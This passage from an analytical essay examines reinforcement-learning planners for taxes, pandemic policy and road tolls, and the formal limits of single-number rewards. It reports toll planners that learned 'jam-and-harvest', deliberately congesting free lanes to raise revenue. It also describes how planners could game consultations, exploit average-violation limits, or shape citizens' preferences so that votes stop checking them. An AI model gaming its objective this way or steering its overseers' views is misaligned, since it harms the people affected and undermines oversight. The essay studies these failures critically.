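One argument is that optimising for a single aim excludes competing political values. Its main example is the conflict between equality and freedom. Suppose a country exempts gifts to religious bodies from tax, and the exemption raises its Gini index from 0.300 to 0.301. A parliament might keep the exemption to protect religious freedom, but a planner that controls exemptions and is rewarded only for lowering the Gini index would abolish it.

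Part of this conflict arises because Mökander and Schroeder's example assumes agreement on a single aim. They expect a real goal to combine several measures, and they note that it would need some limit to stop the system from making everyone equally poor. But adding measures does not remove the problem, since the system still gives no weight to anything left out, and better optimisation can make the problem worse. A legislature revising its taxes every few years may never notice that the exemption affects inequality, but a powerful planner would find it and many others like it. Mökander and Schroeder also note that chance and the discretion of officials have always softened the effects of laws, and that people might dislike some of their laws if the state applied them perfectly.

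The charge about obligation is that citizens see taxes as their contribution to society or to each other, while an optimising state would study each group to learn how to extract the most revenue from it and how to change its behaviour. Mökander and Schroeder appeal to Immanuel Kant's idea that people should not treat each other merely as means. The zero weight in the AI Economist's score is a literal example of treating someone merely as a means, because the richest worker's coins matter only for what they bring to others. However, a human finance minister who sets the top tax rate to raise as much revenue as possible treats top earners the same way. Mökander and Schroeder also concede that taxation is only one part of people's lives.

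They offer no direct evidence that optimised taxes would weaken people's sense of obligation. The closest they cite comes from Steinmo and D'Attoma, who studied several countries, including Sweden and the United States, and found that people trust institutions and obey laws more when rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. This finding could support either side. Americans dislike paying taxes partly because they suspect others get a better deal from exemptions, and an optimiser might remove many of those. But it is hard to think of a tax as one's settled share if it changes whenever the system learns something. The charge is therefore plausible against continuous adjustment, but much weaker against a tax schedule that a planner designs once and a parliament adopts and leaves alone.

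The third charge is that optimisation undermines self-determination, which requires that citizens decide what to aim for while science supplies the means. Mökander and Schroeder's system would learn what influences taxpayers and use that knowledge to shape their future attitudes and preferences. If citizens later approved of their taxes, the system might have partly produced that approval, and a vote would no longer be an independent check on the system.

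The experiments with simulated taxpayers can't show how serious this danger is. Each worker in the AI Economist has a fixed utility formula, so taxes can change what workers do but not what they want. Governments already use taxes, such as those on tobacco, to change behaviour, but they usually announce the purpose, and opponents can argue against it. A learning system could find an effective way to influence people that nobody had proposed. Denying the system data on attitudes would reduce the risk but not remove it, because people's views of what is normal also adapt to the taxes they live with.

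Mökander and Schroeder add that their system would treat the population as experimental subjects. Like the planner in the two-worker economy, it would have to keep testing options that look worse than the best one found so far. In a real country, some people would pay a tax that the system rated as inferior so that it could learn. If the system tested different taxes on different groups, people with equal incomes would pay different amounts. The participants in Zheng and colleagues' online trial volunteered and were paid, but taxpayers can't decline to take part.

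A defender can fairly answer that every tax reform is an experiment with uncertain results, and that governments often learn little from it. But legislators who pass an ordinary reform normally believe it will be an improvement, so this answer does not justify imposing a tax that the state expects to be worse.

### Does writing the aim down help?

Mökander and Schroeder argue that writing the aim down would let people debate it. Few citizens understand the details of tax policy, but most can discuss whether it should reduce inequality, help the poorest or equalise opportunities. Zheng and colleagues hope their published code will receive similar scrutiny.

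Economists can show that ordinary policymaking hides similar value choices by running Piketty and Saez's flat-tax formula in reverse. Instead of starting with g, the average weight on people's extra coins, they start with the tax rate:

g = 1 − t × e / (1 − t)

If a parliament sets a flat tax of 40% and the elasticity e is 0.5, then g is 0.67. The parliament has acted as if extra coins had that average weight, even if no member thought of a number. Once the number is public, voters can say it is too high or too low.

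The calculation has two weaknesses. If e is really 0.25, the same tax implies a g of 0.83, so a factual disagreement about behaviour can look like a disagreement about values. The formula also assumes that the parliament chose the rate to maximise welfare. If members chose 40% because they had promised it at the election, the calculation omits that promise and attributes to them a weighting that played no part in their decision.

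A written objective avoids this guesswork because its weights are the ones the planner uses. Anyone with the AI Economist's formulas can derive the zero weight on the richest worker's coins, or find that its "utilitarian" score can fall when somebody gains. This is an advantage over ordinary policymaking, where nobody can make a similar check on a minister's private judgement.

But people can read a published formula and still miss the values in it. The name "equality times productivity" doesn't reveal the zero. Curry and colleagues' conversion rate between profits and utility appears among technical settings, as does the AI Economist's discount factor, which makes early gains count more than late ones. A public debate limited to the objective's name would miss all three. Designers could make the debate more useful by publishing worked examples, such as the two groups of four workers that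 each score 40, and asking people whether they agree with the ranking.

Mökander and Schroeder also argue that demands for fair, transparent and accountable systems rest on the same belief in calculation that drives rationalisation, so meeting those demands may strengthen it. This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since citizens who can read a formula may decide that they don't want one. But it does identify a bias in the debate. A published formula makes it easy to argue about the weights on what it includes. Someone reading the AI Economist's objective can find the zero weight on the richest worker's coins and object to it, but consent and promises have no term in the formula, so a reader has to notice that they are missing.

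## Can a richer objective hold rights and competing aims?

A designer can try to add promises or consent to a reward function that leaves them out. Whether that is always possible depends on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004. According to the hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total (the average over chance outcomes) of a single number received over time. If this is true, a reward function that leaves out a right is just badly written, but otherwise some aims will be lost however careful the designer is.

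Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning records of everything that happened, and of gambles between histories. An ordinary reward function can reproduce the ranking only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: the ranking covers every pair of options, even if it sometimes rates them equal.
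- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

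Some political values violate these conditions. A citizen who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared, even as equals, rejects completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that include such incomparable values.

### Strict priority

Another citizen might put religious freedom strictly above income, so that money matters only when two options offer equal freedom. This is called lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. This ranking breaks the continuity condition. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that giving each option a single number cannot reproduce such a ranking when both goods vary continuously.

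Dean proves in the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* that no formula can assign a number to every combination of freedom and money if freedom varies continuously and any gain in it outranks any amount of money. Suppose such a formula existed. At each level of freedom, two coins must score higher than one, so the two scores mark out an interval on the number line. At any higher level of freedom, even one coin must score above that whole interval, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

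The proof doesn't apply if both goods come in whole units. If nobody can have more than 1,000 coins, the score "coins minus 1,001 for each violation of religious freedom" always ranks freedom first. But the problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a tax would add 2 coins but carry a 0.1% risk of one violation. The expected penalty is about 1 coin, so the planner accepts the risk. A larger penalty lowers the risk the planner will accept for those 2 coins, but never to zero.

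Few people would want priority this strict. It would require a country to give up half its income to cut the risk of one wrongful church closure from two in a million to one in a million. Many would prefer a minimum standard, with other aims counting once it is met. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that a single score can combine an animal's many drives but does not easily capture minimum requirements, such as keeping the risk of death below a fixed level.

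### Two aims and three budgets

Suppose a town can spend its budget on clinics, legal aid, or both. Splitting the money evenly means paying for two offices, so each service gets less than half of what it would get if the town funded only that service.

| Budget | Clinics | Legal aid | Score with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics only | 10 | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| Legal aid only | 0 | 10 | **5** | 0 |
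| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 | **16** |
| Coin toss between the first two | 5 on average | 5 on average | **5 on average** | 0 on average |

No choice of weights gives the third budget the highest score. If clinics have a weight of w and legal aid 1 − w, the first budget scores 10w and the second 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, while the third always scores 4. The third budget does have the highest product.

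Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, raise this problem against a paper by Sutton and others, which had argued that a single reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state (a description of the planner's situation) and the planner's action. Such a reward can rank every possible learned rule by several objectives only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of the objectives' expected totals. Except in trivial cases, this excludes giving one objective strict priority, setting minimum thresholds and maximising whichever objective does worst. Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, in which similar assumptions about gambles imply that society's utility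 is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

They also report that almost any particular learned rule is the best one under some Markov reward. This is of limited use, because a designer who already knew the right rule would not need to train a planner. Training also rarely finds the best rule in a complex environment, so the reward must rank imperfect rules correctly as well.

The AI Economist multiplies equality by productivity without contradicting Skalse and Abate's theorem, because its state includes each worker's running total of coins and the reward at each step is the change in the product. Bowling and colleagues use the same device to show that a reward that depends on the full history can express any ranking that meets their first four conditions. A designer who uses a weighted sum is therefore choosing to, because a single-number reward does not require one.

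The coin toss is harder to judge. It gives the town an average of 5 for each service, which beats 4 for each, but the town ends up with only clinics or only legal aid. A tenant who is ill and facing eviction needs both, so a citizen can reject the toss without misunderstanding probability.

The product is compatible with either view, depending on the order of calculation. Multiplying the scores in each outcome and then averaging gives the toss 0, so the third budget wins. Averaging first and then multiplying gives the toss 25, and it wins instead. A designer who announced only that the planner would maximise "the product of the two aims" would not have specified which order to use.

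### Equal treatment and memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable learned rules and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those rules the best. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and an acceptable rule uses each action once. Swapping the action names in one state turns this into a requirement of equal treatment.

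Suppose a planner handles a request for a tax exemption from group A and then one from group B. It may grant both or refuse both, but may not treat the groups differently. The designer tries these rewards:

| | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 3 |
| Group B | 2 | 5 |

Granting both requests scores 8, and so does refusing both, but granting A's request and refusing B's scores 11. Changing the numbers in the table doesn't solve the problem. The two equal rules together use each number once, as do the two unequal rules, so the two pairs have the same total. If the equal rules tie for the best score, the unequal rules must tie with them.

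Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

If the state records the decision on group A, the designer can account for equal treatment by subtracting points when the planner decides differently for group B. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) therefore treats the result as a limit of one way of writing goals.

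### Keeping the aims separate

Vamplew and colleagues want planners to keep a separate score for each aim. The planner would learn a range of plans with different trade-offs, and people would choose one, review the results and adjust their choice. A parliament could then compare the three budgets side by side, and the engineers would not have to fix the weights in advance. After a bad outcome, officials could also see which trade-off had led to it.

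Such a menu has to be short enough to read. If weights are set in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 11 possible weightings for two aims and 92,378 for ten. A planner that searches only through weighted sums will also never put the third budget on the menu. Separate scores could make it harder for two-level learning to reach a stable outcome. Vamplew and colleagues point out that when players in a game each have several objectives, there may be no Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own behaviour.

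To give one aim strict priority over another, a planner can use an ordered list of rewards and consult the second only to break ties in the first. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe when a goal needs such a list and show that the best learned rules still keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn the separate scores from people's comparisons of pairs of histories. Each person indicates which history better serves each value and which is better overall. The system learns one reward per value, groups people who weight the values similarly, and trains a separate rule for each group. The researchers tested the method in two artificial environments.

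Their method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This may be reasonable in medicine, their example, but in tax debates some people use "freedom" to mean keeping what they earn, while others mean having enough to live on. The method also combines the values in a weighted sum, so it couldn't represent a group that prefers the third budget. Its measure of fit is an average over people, so the fit would be 99% if the learned weights matched every comparison by 99 people and none by the hundredth. A country can't usually give each group its own tax system, so somebody still has to combine the groups' aims.

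### Rights as limits on the planner

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one score while keeping another within a limit. This seems closer to how constitutions work, since a right restricts what a government may do in pursuit of its other aims. But the limit usually applies to an expected total. If a planner must keep wrongful tax penalties below 1% of taxpayers on average, almost 10,000 people could be wrongly penalised in a country with a million taxpayers. If looser checks raise more revenue, a planner rewarded for revenue would tend to use nearly the whole allowance. The limit also doesn't prevent all the wrongful penalties from falling on the same minority.

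A limit on average violations can allow a planner to use a forbidden rule some of the time. Suppose rule A scores 5 points a year with no violations, rule B scores 10 with two violations, and the limit is an average of one violation a year. Using B every year would exceed the limit. But a planner that chooses between A and B by coin toss each year averages 7.5 points and one violation, which meets the limit and scores higher than using A every year. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break the independence condition.

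In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write the limits on an agent's behavior in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The reward describes the agent's mission, and the logic restricts how the agent may carry it out. They argue that some norms are hard to express as numerical rewards. For example, a home-care robot may have to follow the norms that breakfast should come after the shower on most days, and medication after breakfast except on fasting days.

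Their norms still contain probabilities. In one test on a six-state grid, the agent had to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. The best rule that met this norm failed in 10% of runs. Makarova and Abbas answer the objection that such thresholds are arbitrary by noting that engineers often derive them from component failure rates, but there is no comparable source for deciding what share of people it is acceptable to punish without a hearing.

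The method guarantees only that no single permitted change would improve the rule it finds. In the grid test it found the best rule in at most 42 of 100 runs, even with random exploration. It also doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms, which are common in disputes about rights.

A designer can instead set the limit at zero. The number of violations can't be negative, so an average of zero means there are none, at least in the simulator. When the planner would commit the violation, the designer can remove the action, as Zheng and colleagues did by giving all workers the same tax schedule. Zero is harder to achieve when the violation depends on chance or on other people. If the rule is that no family may lose its home because of a tax, there may be no tax that satisfies it. A designer who sets the limit above zero is choosing how many such families to accept. A court would treat each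 breach of a right as a wrong that needs a remedy, but a planner meets its constraint as long as the average stays within the limit.

### Putting procedure into the state

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. Under such a reward, a tax imposed overnight scores the same as one announced a year ahead if people end up with the same money. Designers can fix this by adding history to the state. For example, the simulator stores a 1 if the planner announced the tax a year ahead and a 0 if it didn't, and the reward subtracts 5 points for a tax imposed without notice.

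Memory can hold promises and earlier decisions in the same way, and it can also record that a choice was made by lot. If a clinic can go to either of two equally needy towns, a reward based only on where the clinic ends up can't score a fair draw higher than an official's whim. But each yes-or-no fact added to memory doubles the number of possible states, so 20 such facts multiply it by more than a million. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on complete histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

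But once the reward includes points for procedure, the planner will trade procedure off against other gains. If skipping the notice carries a penalty of 5, the planner will skip it whenever a surprise tax gains more than 5, for example by taxing savings before their owners can move them. A larger penalty can prevent this.

Consultation is harder to include in the objective. Suppose the planner gains 3 points for every consultation that attracts 500 replies and loses 1 point for each one it holds. It will hold as many as it can and look for the easiest way to get 500 replies, even if the questions are trivial. The designer might then give the points only if the planner changes the tax afterwards. The planner could earn them by proposing a rate slightly higher than the one that scores best and then lowering it. Replies may help the planner find a tax that scores better, but they can't change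 how taxes are scored.

Human officials also hold token consultations to satisfy legal requirements. But an official can read an objection and conclude that the aim itself was wrong, which a planner with a fixed reward can't do.

A right of appeal raises a different difficulty, because it matters even in a year when nobody uses it. Skalse and Abate call such requirements "modal" because they concern what could happen as well as what does. They prove that a designer can write an ordinary reward for a modal requirement in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the requirement is trivial. For example, a designer could add a variable to the state that equals 1 whenever the appeals office is open. If the office later introduced a fee that poor taxpayers couldn't afford, the variable would still equal 1, although those taxpayers could no longer appeal.

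### Formal limits and design habits

The formal limits are narrow. A single number can't represent strict priority between two continuous quantities or values that people hold to be incomparable, and it generally can't represent a minimum standard that applies to averages. Designers can get around some of these limits with separate scores or restrictions on what the planner can change, but they then have to use a different training method or choose thresholds.

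Most of the tax planners' omissions are not on that list. A designer could record last year's announced tax, compare each worker's income with the labour behind it, or require a minimum income in every outcome. These omissions come from habit, and correcting them may reduce performance only slightly. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained systems to sort complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings, and report that adding fairness between neighbourhoods to the reward reduced speed by only 4% to 7%. But their fairness term depends on the number of complaints, and they cite evidence that some neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others. Unless the designers correct for this, neighbourhoods that complain less will seem to need less help. Aldridge and colleagues recommend human oversight and giving the people affected a role in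 designing the reward.

Consent is a different case, because no theorem prevents the model's state from recording that taxpayers approved a tax, or the reward from adding points for their approval. But taxpayers who want their consent to be required want their refusal to stop the tax. If refusal only lowers the planner's reward, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. A veto limits what the planner may do without their agreement, and no term in the reward can impose that limit.

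## Does a policy that wins in the simulator work outside it?

Even a reward function that everyone accepts can only rank the outcomes the simulator predicts. If real people respond to a tax differently from the simulated ones, a policy that scores well in training can do harm in practice.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for using statistical models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships the models rely on.

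The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a central bank has aimed for 2% inflation for years and everybody expects 2%. Unemployment has been 6% when inflation was 2%, and 5% when inflation overshot to 4%. A planner trained on a line fitted to these data would predict that 6% inflation lowers unemployment to 4%. It might at first, but the line holds only while people expect 2% inflation. If the bank keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6% with inflation three times as high as before.

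The AI Economist's workers adapt, which is an advantage over a fitted line, but this doesn't justify the claim by Zheng and colleagues that the method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". The workers can adapt only within the actions, utility formula and institutions that the designers gave them. For example, they can't form a union or vote the planner out.

Leaving a single action out of the simulator can reverse the recommendation. In the two-worker economy, with the poorer worker's well-being as the reward, suppose the richer worker could move abroad and have a well-being of 15 there. If the richer worker leaves, the poorer one pays the tax alone and gets all of it back.

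| Tax rate | Richer worker's well-being if they stay | Poorer worker if nobody can leave | Poorer worker if the richer one can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 16.8 | 7.2 | **7.2** |
| 40% | 13.2 | **7.8** | 4.2 |
| 60% | 9.2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

A planner trained in a simulator without emigration chooses a 40% tax rate. Where workers can emigrate, that rate drives the richer worker away and leaves the poorer one worse off than with no tax. More training would not help, because nobody emigrates in the simulator.

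Zheng and colleagues justify assuming rational workers by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and that people face them repeatedly. That is a good reason to expect people to respond skilfully, but it doesn't establish which responses are open to them. Curry and colleagues also say that modelling individuals addresses the Lucas critique, but they set aside which motives and options those individuals should have. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), an economics blog post, makes a similar complaint about the models Lucas's own followers built. It argues that these models had to be drastically simplified before they could produce any numbers, and that their forecasts still depended on quantities that might shift.

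Karten and colleagues say that letting their simulated workers elect the planner "mitigates the Lucas critique". Elections let the rules change along with the economy, but the result is reliable only to the extent that the workers resemble real voters.

### How clever are the simulated people?

Designers also have to decide how well the simulated people pursue their interests. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this matters for firms. It starts from an existing model with 1,000 workers, 120 firms and a bank, in which firms follow simple rules, such as raising their price if they sell out while charging less than the average. It then replaces up to 20 of the 100 consumer-goods firms with programs that learn to maximise profit.

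When each consumer compared two firms before buying, a single learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, but when each compared five, it undercut its rivals and took a large share of the market. When three or more learners shared one learned rule, they charged roughly the market price.

Adding any number of learners raised total output but did not always improve stability. One or two undercutting learners made the rule-following firms more likely to go bankrupt and output more volatile than in the original model. Three or more learners with a shared rule made output steadier. Learners with separate rules kept undercutting for longer and caused more volatility than those with a shared rule.

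Researchers can have agents share a rule simply to make training more efficient. In Brusatin and colleagues' simulation, that choice helped determine whether an economy of clever firms looked stable. They did not include a government that learns, so they didn't measure the effect on a planner. But a planner choosing a business tax would face a different economy in each case, and might well choose a different tax.

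### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they might behave more like people than profit-maximising programs do. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations built on this idea in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that testing was weak, with many studies judging their agents only on whether their behaviour seemed believable. More recent studies have compared the models with measurements of real behaviour.

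In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested eight language models and ten "decision models", a newer type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. One test used a US survey that asked households how they would adjust their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. Most of the language models gave nearly the same answer every time. On a measure of distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match, they scored between 1.22 and 2.47. An even spread of answers over all seven options would have scored 0.66.

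The best decision models came closer to the spread of human answers than any language model did, although the language models were better at giving the most common human answer in a set of economic games. In another test, based on an experiment with real job applicants, the language models chose between a standard call-centre job and one with different working arrangements. As the wage gap changed, people shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly.

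A tax simulator can be right about the typical worker and still recommend a bad tax if its workers all cut their hours abruptly at the same tax rate. Suppose 100 simulated workers all do so once the rate passes 41%. A planner can then set the rate at 40% without losing any work. But if real workers' thresholds are spread evenly between 21% and 61%, nearly half of them will already have cut their hours at 40%.

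In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated the economy of a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents that worked, ran businesses and set prices. When the researchers raised the number of arriving tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly changed and the agents altered only 0.3% of menu prices. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who spent 3% to 4% of it, compared with the 20% to 50% typical of human households. The comparison is rough, because the agents had only about 13 days to spend the money.

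A government that used this simulated town to test a cash handout would conclude that handouts do almost nothing for local business. Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so a test with a different model might lead to a different conclusion. The results also depended on the length of the simulation. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end. In a single run of 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

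Simulated financial markets may also misrepresent how people trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites research in which language-model traders kept prices close to an asset's underlying value, with smaller bubbles than human traders produce in experiments. If a regulator used such traders to test a rule meant to prevent bubbles, few would form even without the rule.

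### Fitting the simulator to a pandemic

Another approach is to fit the simulator to real events. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also built the AI Economist, did this for the first year of COVID-19 in the United States. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each chooses one of ten levels of restrictions and can change it at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days, a federal planner decides how much to pay residents, from nothing to about $55 per person per day.

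The researchers fitted the model to 2020 data on restrictions, deaths and unemployment. In the model, tighter restrictions slow infections after a delay of 29 days and put people out of work. Each government maximises:

score = α × health + (1 − α) × economy

The health term falls with each death, and the economy term rises with output, though by less and less. Nobody knows what weight a real governor gave to health, so for each government the researchers chose the health weight, α, that would make its actual record the best available. This assumes that the governors were optimising the same formula.

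The learned rules are deliberately simple. A rule multiplies each observation, such as the number of infected people, by a learned weight, adds up the results to score each of the ten levels, and converts the scores into probabilities. Anyone can read the weights, which make tighter restrictions more likely as infections rise and looser ones more likely as vaccinations rise. They also make looser restrictions more likely simply because time has passed, and Trott and colleagues suggest that an official might want to remove that feature.

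In the simulation, the learned rules imposed tighter restrictions at first and relaxed them sooner than the real governments did. By the end of April 2021, there had been considerably fewer deaths, but average unemployment was higher. The federal score was 4.7% better than under the real policies, and the scores of 33 of the 51 state-level governments improved. The comparison favors the learned rules, because the researchers trained them in a simulator fitted to data from all of 2020, which no governor had in March of that year.

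When the researchers ran the model with the real restrictions, it accounted for 80% of the variation in unemployment in 2020 but only 39% of the variation in deaths. For early 2021, which they had not used to fit the model, the figures were 54% and 35%. Because the model misses most of the variation in deaths, it is a weak basis for trading deaths against jobs.

Trott and colleagues also tested how the learned rules would perform if their estimates were wrong. Without changing the rules, they varied how strongly infections responded to restrictions by up to 15% in either direction, and how strongly unemployment responded by up to 50%. The learned rules still beat the real policies in most combinations, but not in some where both responses were far from the original estimates.

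These tests varied the strength of the responses but kept the same equations. In every version, the virus never crosses a state border, vaccination gives complete immunity, and people comply with a second lockdown as well as with the first. The Lucas critique applies directly to that last assumption, because the simulated governments learn while the public's response is a line fitted to how people behaved under the real policies of 2020. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may tire of long restrictions, and they do not endorse using the learned rules for actual policy.

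### When the planner causes the traffic jam

Motorway tolls show how much a simulator's equations can matter. Some US motorways have free lanes alongside express lanes, whose tolls change with the traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes* (Pandey, Wang and Boyles, 2019) trained policies to set these tolls in simulations that included roads in Dallas and Austin.

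Researchers trained a planner to maximise revenue in Dallas, then tested it on different simulated drivers without retraining it. When they changed traffic volumes or how much drivers valued their time, its revenue stayed within about 12% of what a freshly trained planner earned. When they changed the formula for how drivers choose a lane, revenue fell to 40% of the maximum. The planner would have looked robust if they had varied only numerical parameters, as Trott and colleagues did.

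The same planners illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a police force judged on the share of crimes it solves can improve its figures by not recording the hard cases.

Toll revenue is normally a fair measure of how useful an express lane is, because drivers pay to save time, but the operator can also charge more when the free lanes slow down. Suppose a driver values time at $20 an hour. If the free lanes take 15 minutes and the express lane takes 9, the driver will pay up to $2. If the free lanes slow down to 21 minutes, the driver will pay up to $4. The operator can then charge twice as much, even though the express lane is no faster and everyone in the free lanes has lost six minutes.

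The revenue-maximising planners learned to exploit this. They set high tolls early, so that drivers crowded into the free lanes and jammed them, and later collected high tolls from drivers who wanted to escape the jam. Pandey and colleagues call this "jam-and-harvest". The table compares these planners with others trained to minimise the total time all vehicles spend on the road.

| Road | Planner's aim | Toll revenue | Total time on the road |
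|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Most revenue | $4,718 | 1,396 hours |
| Dallas | Least travel time | $254 | 642 hours |
| Austin | Most revenue | $18,740 | 9,618 hours |
| Austin | Least travel time | $655 | 4,022 hours |

In Austin, the revenue-maximising tolls added about 5,600 hours to total travel time over a three-hour evening peak and raised about $18,100 more, or only about $3.20 for each added hour.

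The jams came from setting tolls to maximise revenue, not from reinforcement learning itself. A conventional formula that adjusts the toll to the number of cars in the express lane also caused jams when the researchers tuned it for revenue. In Dallas it raised $4,308 and took 1,357 hours of drivers' time. The learned tolls took the same strategy further and earned 9.5% more. Raising revenue and keeping travel times short don't always conflict. On a simple test road with one entrance and one exit, the revenue-maximising tolls added only about 1% to travel time, because the free lanes filled up quickly anyway.

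Pandey and colleagues tried to prevent the jams by subtracting $3,000 from the planner's reward whenever the free lanes held over 700 more vehicles than the express lanes. In Dallas, seven of ten training runs produced tolls that stayed within the limit, and the best of these earned about $2,800. The penalty worked in those runs only because the researchers already knew that the planner would cause jams.

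Goodhart's law also applies to the simulator, because a simulated score is a measure of how well a policy would do in reality. Suppose ten taxes would all score 100 in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The tax that looks best will, on average, look about 8 points better than it is. With 1,000 taxes, the gap grows to about 16 points. A planner that searches more widely is therefore more likely to pick a tax because of an error in its score. It can also exploit systematic errors, as in the climate simulator where a tariff cost the targeted region nothing.

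### Whose losses does the model count?

The choice of model can decide a political question, such as how much relief to pay households, before anyone sets the weights in the reward. In the period that Trott and colleagues simulated, the federal government actually paid households $630 billion in direct relief, while the learned rule paid $35 billion.

The gap comes largely from how the simulator accounts for relief payments. A payment counts as extra output for the state that receives it. For the country as a whole, the simulator adds the payment to output, then subtracts it along with the cost of borrowing. If borrowing $1 costs $1.10, for example, $100 of relief lowers national output by $10. Relief can therefore raise the federal score only by leading states to keep tighter restrictions.

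The simulator has no households, so whether someone who has lost their job can pay the rent does not affect the score. Part of the 4.7% gain is money saved by not paying relief. When the federal planner's weight on health relative to the economy was quadrupled, relief rose to $4.4 trillion, about 125 times the original amount. That money still went toward tighter restrictions rather than helping people pay rent.

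Trott and colleagues say that real use would require representative stakeholders to help define social welfare. But a public debate about how to weigh health against the economy could easily miss a problem in how the model defines national output, so people would also need a say in the model.

The model also assumes that unemployment, the disease and the restrictions affect everyone in a state equally, because the researchers lacked data on different groups. Closing restaurants puts waiters out of work while many office workers carry on from home, but the score reflects only the total. Missing data is a fair reason to simplify a proof of concept, but in a system that governs people, the same simplification would give the groups with the poorest data the least influence on the result.

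Even the toll planner's more public-spirited aim of reducing total travel time involves a choice of this kind. The planner adds up travel time by vehicle, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with one person in it.

### Are ordinary models any better?

Defenders can reply that governments already rely on models, many of them cruder. Curry and colleagues note that standard economic models often use one representative consumer for the whole population and assume that prices always balance supply and demand. Saxena and colleagues add that many still assume fully informed people who optimise perfectly, despite decades of evidence against it. The Saez tax formula has a similar weakness, because the elasticity estimated from data in the AI Economist's simulation was far below the value that worked best. In March 2020, governors had no reliable model of the pandemic.

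This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect simulator before using one. Outsiders can also check a published simulator, as they can a published reward function. A rival team found the tariff flaw by running the climate simulator, and readers of Trott and colleagues' equations can see how relief enters the accounts.

But a crude model does less damage when people treat it as one piece of evidence. Officials usually compare a handful of options, so they are less likely to choose the one a modelling error favours most. They can also act on things the model leaves out, as the real federal government did when it paid relief that this simulator would have scored as a loss.

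Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a learned rule in models with different equations, as Hinterlang and Tänzer did with their interest-rate rules in 11 other models. Pandey and colleagues recommend fitting the lane-choice formula to real drivers before training, then retraining the planner on live traffic. Retraining would correct some errors, though drivers would pay the bad tolls in the meantime. A planner rewarded for revenue would still have the wrong goal, and would use the live data to get better at causing jams.

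## Does voting on the objective make the result democratic?

In the systems described so far, researchers or companies chose the planner's goal. Researchers have also proposed two ways to let the people affected choose it. Designers can reward the planner for the votes its rules win, or people can vote on a social welfare function for the planner to maximise.

### An investment game with unequal players

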